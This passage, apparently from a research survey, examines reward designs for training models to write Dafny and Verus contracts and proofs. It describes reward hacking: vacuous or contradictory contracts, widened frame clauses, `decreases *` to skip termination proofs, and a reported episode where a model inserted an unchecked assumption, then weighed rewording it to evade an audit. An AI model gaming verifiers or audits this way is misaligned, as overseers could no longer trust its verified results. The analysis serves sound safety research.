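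The thesis filtered its data in response. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny tasks from a wider benchmark on difficulty, how faithfully the contract matched the description, and how much of the solution the contract revealed. Only 1,149 tasks remained, including 196 of the 677 from the original source of exercises.

In a new run on the filtered tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The filter also removed easy tasks and the new run used a different output format, so the drop from 0.581 doesn't measure how much weak contracts had raised the first run's reward. A later run with a larger model and up to four attempts per task raised the share of held-out tasks verified from 5.4% to 31.1%.

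### Rewarding contracts that match a reference

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) reversed the arrangement. They supplied Dafny code and trained models to write the contract and loop invariants. One of their rewards, the closest to the incentive described at the start of this section, counted only whether the result compiled and verified. Another, the subset reward, also compared the contract with a reference. The table gives results for their smallest and largest models on held-out programs.

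| Model and training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before reinforcement learning | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5B, verification reward | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5B, subset reward | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14B, before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14B, verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14B, subset reward | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Training with the verification reward nearly tripled the smallest model's acceptance rate but barely improved its contracts. Assuming every contract that matched the reference also verified, the share of its accepted contracts that were as strong as the reference fell from about 54% to 22%.

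Yan and colleagues found that the models left out clauses they could not prove and added empty ones, such as a postcondition that the length of a sequence is at least 0. In one example, the code searches a grid for the letter "p". The model trained with the verification reward dropped the reference's requirement that the grid contain a "p", which widened the precondition, and its postcondition gave only a range for the coordinates. The paper's examples of weak contracts have uninformative postconditions rather than contradictory preconditions, which fits the expectation that training would reach weak postconditions first.

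The subset reward uses two implications. Let P and Q be the generated precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ those of the reference:

- P₀ ⇒ P
- P₀ ⇒ (Q ⇒ Q₀)

As in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a contradictory P fails P₀ ⇒ P if the reference admits at least one input, so it cannot earn this reward. The condition on postconditions cannot rule out a contradictory P, because it doesn't mention P.

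The protection fails if the reference precondition P₀ is contradictory. Both implications then hold whatever the model writes, so any accepted contract earns the full reward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references, the pipeline kept those that Dafny verified, and people only spot-checked the results. Ordinary verification would not have removed a contradictory reference.

Neither implication includes frame clauses. Suppose the reference for a bank deposit allows only the balance to change. A generated contract with the same postcondition but `modifies this` passes the test, although a caller can no longer conclude that the account's limit stays the same. The test covers the limit only if the reference has a postcondition about it. The model does not write the code in this task, so a wide frame does no immediate damage, but a model could carry the habit over to tasks where a wide frame is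 harmful.

The implications don't cover termination measures either, so a model could write `decreases *` to avoid a difficult termination proof and still get the full reward. If the supplied code never returns, the test even favours the absurd postcondition `false`, which Dafny accepts with `decreases *` and which implies every Q₀.

After training, the models wrote some useful `modifies` and `decreases` clauses on loops, which Yan and colleagues present as novel specifications. One of these, `decreases nK_s - k` for a loop that runs while `k < nK_s`, gives the same measure Dafny would have inferred if the models had omitted the clause.

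### Rewarding contracts that reject wrong outputs

Comparing a contract with a reference gives no further credit once the contract is stronger than the reference, even if both are weak. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference constrained the result only when the method returned true. A model trained against a reference wrote a contract that also covered a match in the first position. This earned full credit, but the contract still allowed the method to miss a match later in the list.

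SpecRL instead tests each contract on outputs that the code cannot produce. A language model proposes inputs, Dafny runs the supplied code on them, and the model then changes the outputs. For a method that returns the largest element, the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] gives 5, and the changed output might be 100. The contract rejects this pair if P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y) is false. In the list example, the reference rejected two of eight wrong outputs, the contract trained against a reference rejected five, and the SpecRL contract rejected all eight.

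The reward has four parts: 0.05 if the output contains a usable Dafny file, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 in proportion to the wrong outputs the contract rejects. A contradictory precondition makes P(x) false for every input, so P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y) is always true. The contract then rejects nothing and earns none of the last 0.50. A precondition that is too narrow also loses credit, because it cannot reject a wrong output for an input it excludes, such as the empty array.

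But a contradictory contract that verifies still earns 0.50, while an honest contract that compiles but fails to verify earns 0.20. GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts earn 0.20 and the contradictory one earns 0.50, its advantage is 2.65, the same as when the rewards were 0 and 1. The penalty matters only when the group contains an attempt with a higher reward. If one of the seven honest attempts earns the full 1.0, its advantage is about 2.5 and the contradictory attempt's advantage falls to 0.6.

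Huang and colleagues recognised this danger and gave a total reward of 0 to trivial clauses such as `requires false` and `ensures true`. They do not describe proving that the precondition is satisfiable, so a less obvious contradiction, such as requiring `hi` to be both less than the array's length and equal to it, could still keep its 0.50. However, some programs contain a second method that calls the first, and verification would usually fail at that call.

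SpecRL's tests can catch almost no missing frame conditions. The generated test predicate takes a method's inputs and return values, without separate records of the heap before and after the call, so it could not evaluate `a[1] == old(a[1])`. A method like `SetFirst`, which changes an array and returns nothing, gives the tests no output to alter. The construction also excluded most methods inside classes, where frames matter most. It kept 4,663 of the 15,906 valid programs in the main source.

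Nontermination is less of a concern here because the code is fixed and has already returned on the inputs used to build the tests. A model that changes the code scores 0. Huang and colleagues rely on Dafny's default termination check and do not mention a penalty for `decreases *`, so a model could still use it to skip the termination proof.

The tests led to stronger contracts. On a benchmark of longer programs not used in training, the 7B model's contracts rejected 24.3% of the wrong outputs on average, compared with 18.2% before reinforcement learning and 17.6% with the reference-based reward. When Huang and colleagues trained a smaller model without the verification part of the reward, its contracts rejected more wrong outputs, but fewer of the contracts verified than before training. They do not report how often any of the models wrote a contradictory precondition.

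### Supplying the contract and auditing the answer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, took the contract out of the model's hands. The model receives a contract, writes the proof or both code and proof, and may call the verifier over as many as 20 turns. An audit compares the returned contract with the original clause by clause and looks for assumptions, axioms and directives that bypass the verifier. The scores put an honest failure above any cheat that the audit detects:

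| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the contract intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered contract | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should have proved | −2 or less |

A partial proof earns credit for the share of the supplied task's proof obligations that it discharges, so a model can't raise its share by adding easy obligations, such as the loop invariant `true`. When the model writes the code, a postcondition has weight 1 and termination has weight 0.25.

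Under this design, a model that introduces a contradictory precondition fails the audit. But the audit checks only that the contract is unchanged, so if the supplied precondition is already contradictory, any body can verify with the contract intact and score at least 2.

The detailed description of the audit lists signatures, preconditions, postconditions, termination measures and type declarations, but not `modifies` or `reads` clauses. Ma and colleagues do say more generally that the check catches any clause a model adds, drops, weakens or strengthens. If the comparison omits frame clauses, a model could widen one undetected. Even a complete comparison would still let the model change anything the original contract does not protect.

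The audit should catch `decreases *` in Dafny. A model may write termination measures on its own loops, but `decreases *` must also appear in the method's header, where it counts as a change to the contract. In Verus, the opt-out from termination checking is an attribute, so the audit catches it only if the attribute is on its list of forbidden constructs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the audit is only as strong as its list. They evaluated on Verus but did not train on it.

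After training, a 35B model verified 93.5% of held-out DafnyBench tasks in which it wrote both code and proof, up from 66.1%. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, the trained model verified 71.0%. Audit failures fell close to zero on DafnyBench and to 0.4% of submissions on a second benchmark built from real changes to Python projects. The model evidently stopped using the shortcuts that the audit detects, but it may have used others, since these figures would count an undetected shortcut as a success.

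### Filtering accepted programs before training

Some systems use the verifier as a filter instead of computing a numerical reward. They generate many programs, keep those the verifier accepts and train a model on them. Ma and colleagues cite AlphaVerus as an earlier system that uses the verifier as a filter in a self-improvement loop. If acceptance is the only filter, every shortcut that passes becomes an example for the model to imitate in the next round. The endless loop in `rolling_max` came from a pipeline that reused accepted programs this way.

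Additional filters can check the contract itself. According to Huang and colleagues, SAFE, which generates Verus contracts and proofs for existing Rust code, used symbolic tests to check whether a contract admits correct behaviour and excludes incorrect behaviour. Such pipelines can be expensive to run. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites one that needed a month of non-stop GPT-4o calls.

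A filter for contracts also has to treat preconditions and postconditions differently. An always-true postcondition guarantees nothing. For preconditions, the dangerous case is one that is always false, while an always-true precondition only means that the function accepts every input of the right type. *EXVERUS* includes a function that adds the numbers from 1 to `n`, with the precondition `n >= 0`. This precondition is redundant because `n` has the type `nat`, which already excludes negative numbers, but the postcondition gives the exact sum. A filter that discarded every tautology would therefore throw away a good contract.

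The filter in the MIT thesis relied on a model's ratings. A faithfulness rating could catch a missing guarantee that some data stays unchanged, which no simple proof check can recognise without knowing the task. But it is a poor substitute for a proof for deciding whether a precondition is contradictory.

### Reward designs and the three gaps

None of the four experiments trained a model to write both the contract and the code, although a model that writes both can exploit all three gaps. A model that writes only the contract cannot add an endless loop or damage data, and one that writes only the code cannot add a contradictory precondition. The table's entries for the three gaps are inferred from the definition of each reward, and only the last column reports measurements.

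| Reward | Contradictory precondition | Frame gap | Nontermination | Shown by experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance only, model writes the contract | full reward | full reward | Dafny blocks it unless the model writes `decreases *` | acceptance rises much faster than contract quality |
| Supplied contract, `requires` and `ensures` compared | model cannot add one | `modifies` not compared | `decreases *` not compared | in logged outputs, the model exploits weak supplied contracts |
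| Comparison with a reference | fails if the reference admits any input | caught only if a reference postcondition covers the data | termination measures not compared | more contracts match the reference, somewhat fewer verify |
| Rejection of wrong outputs | loses half the reward; literal `requires false` earns 0 | not tested | `decreases *` not penalised, but the code is fixed | contracts reject more wrong outputs |
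| Supplied contract with an audit | model cannot add one | unclear whether the audit compares `modifies` | caught in Dafny method headers | detected violations become rare |

No experiment measured how often training produced any of the three gaps. The results in the last column mostly concern weak postconditions, or shortcuts that the audit was built to detect.

### Exploitation, selection and ordinary error

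A vacuous contract can be an ordinary mistake, such as mixing two conventions for the end of a range. It can also be a habit that training strengthened because it scored well, without the model representing it as a trick. Or the model may represent the contract as useless and submit it to get the reward. The verifier's output is the same in all three cases.

A model asked to satisfy `result >= 0` might return 0 without any training, so evidence of selection has to come from comparing models trained with different rewards. Yan and colleagues trained the same starting models with and without the subset reward and got weaker contracts without it. The MIT run is less conclusive. Its outputs became shorter and more uniform as the reward rose, which fits selection, but the thesis has no second model trained on the same tasks with a different reward.

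Deliberate exploitation is harder to establish, and the best evidence is a single episode that Ma and colleagues describe. The model worked out that the supplied contract was impossible to satisfy and inserted an unchecked assumption, after which the verifier accepted everything. The audit penalised the submission, and in the next turn the model discussed whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit. This discussion is good evidence that the model was trying to evade the audit, though it had no honest way to complete the proof.

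No comparable record exists for `rolling_max`. Its unfinished proof and pointless loop look deliberate, but the same code could come from a model that had learned that such loops make errors disappear. For contradictory preconditions, the evidence shows only ordinary error. Models occasionally wrote them when prompted for contracts, and researchers have not reported whether the rate rises during training against the verifier.
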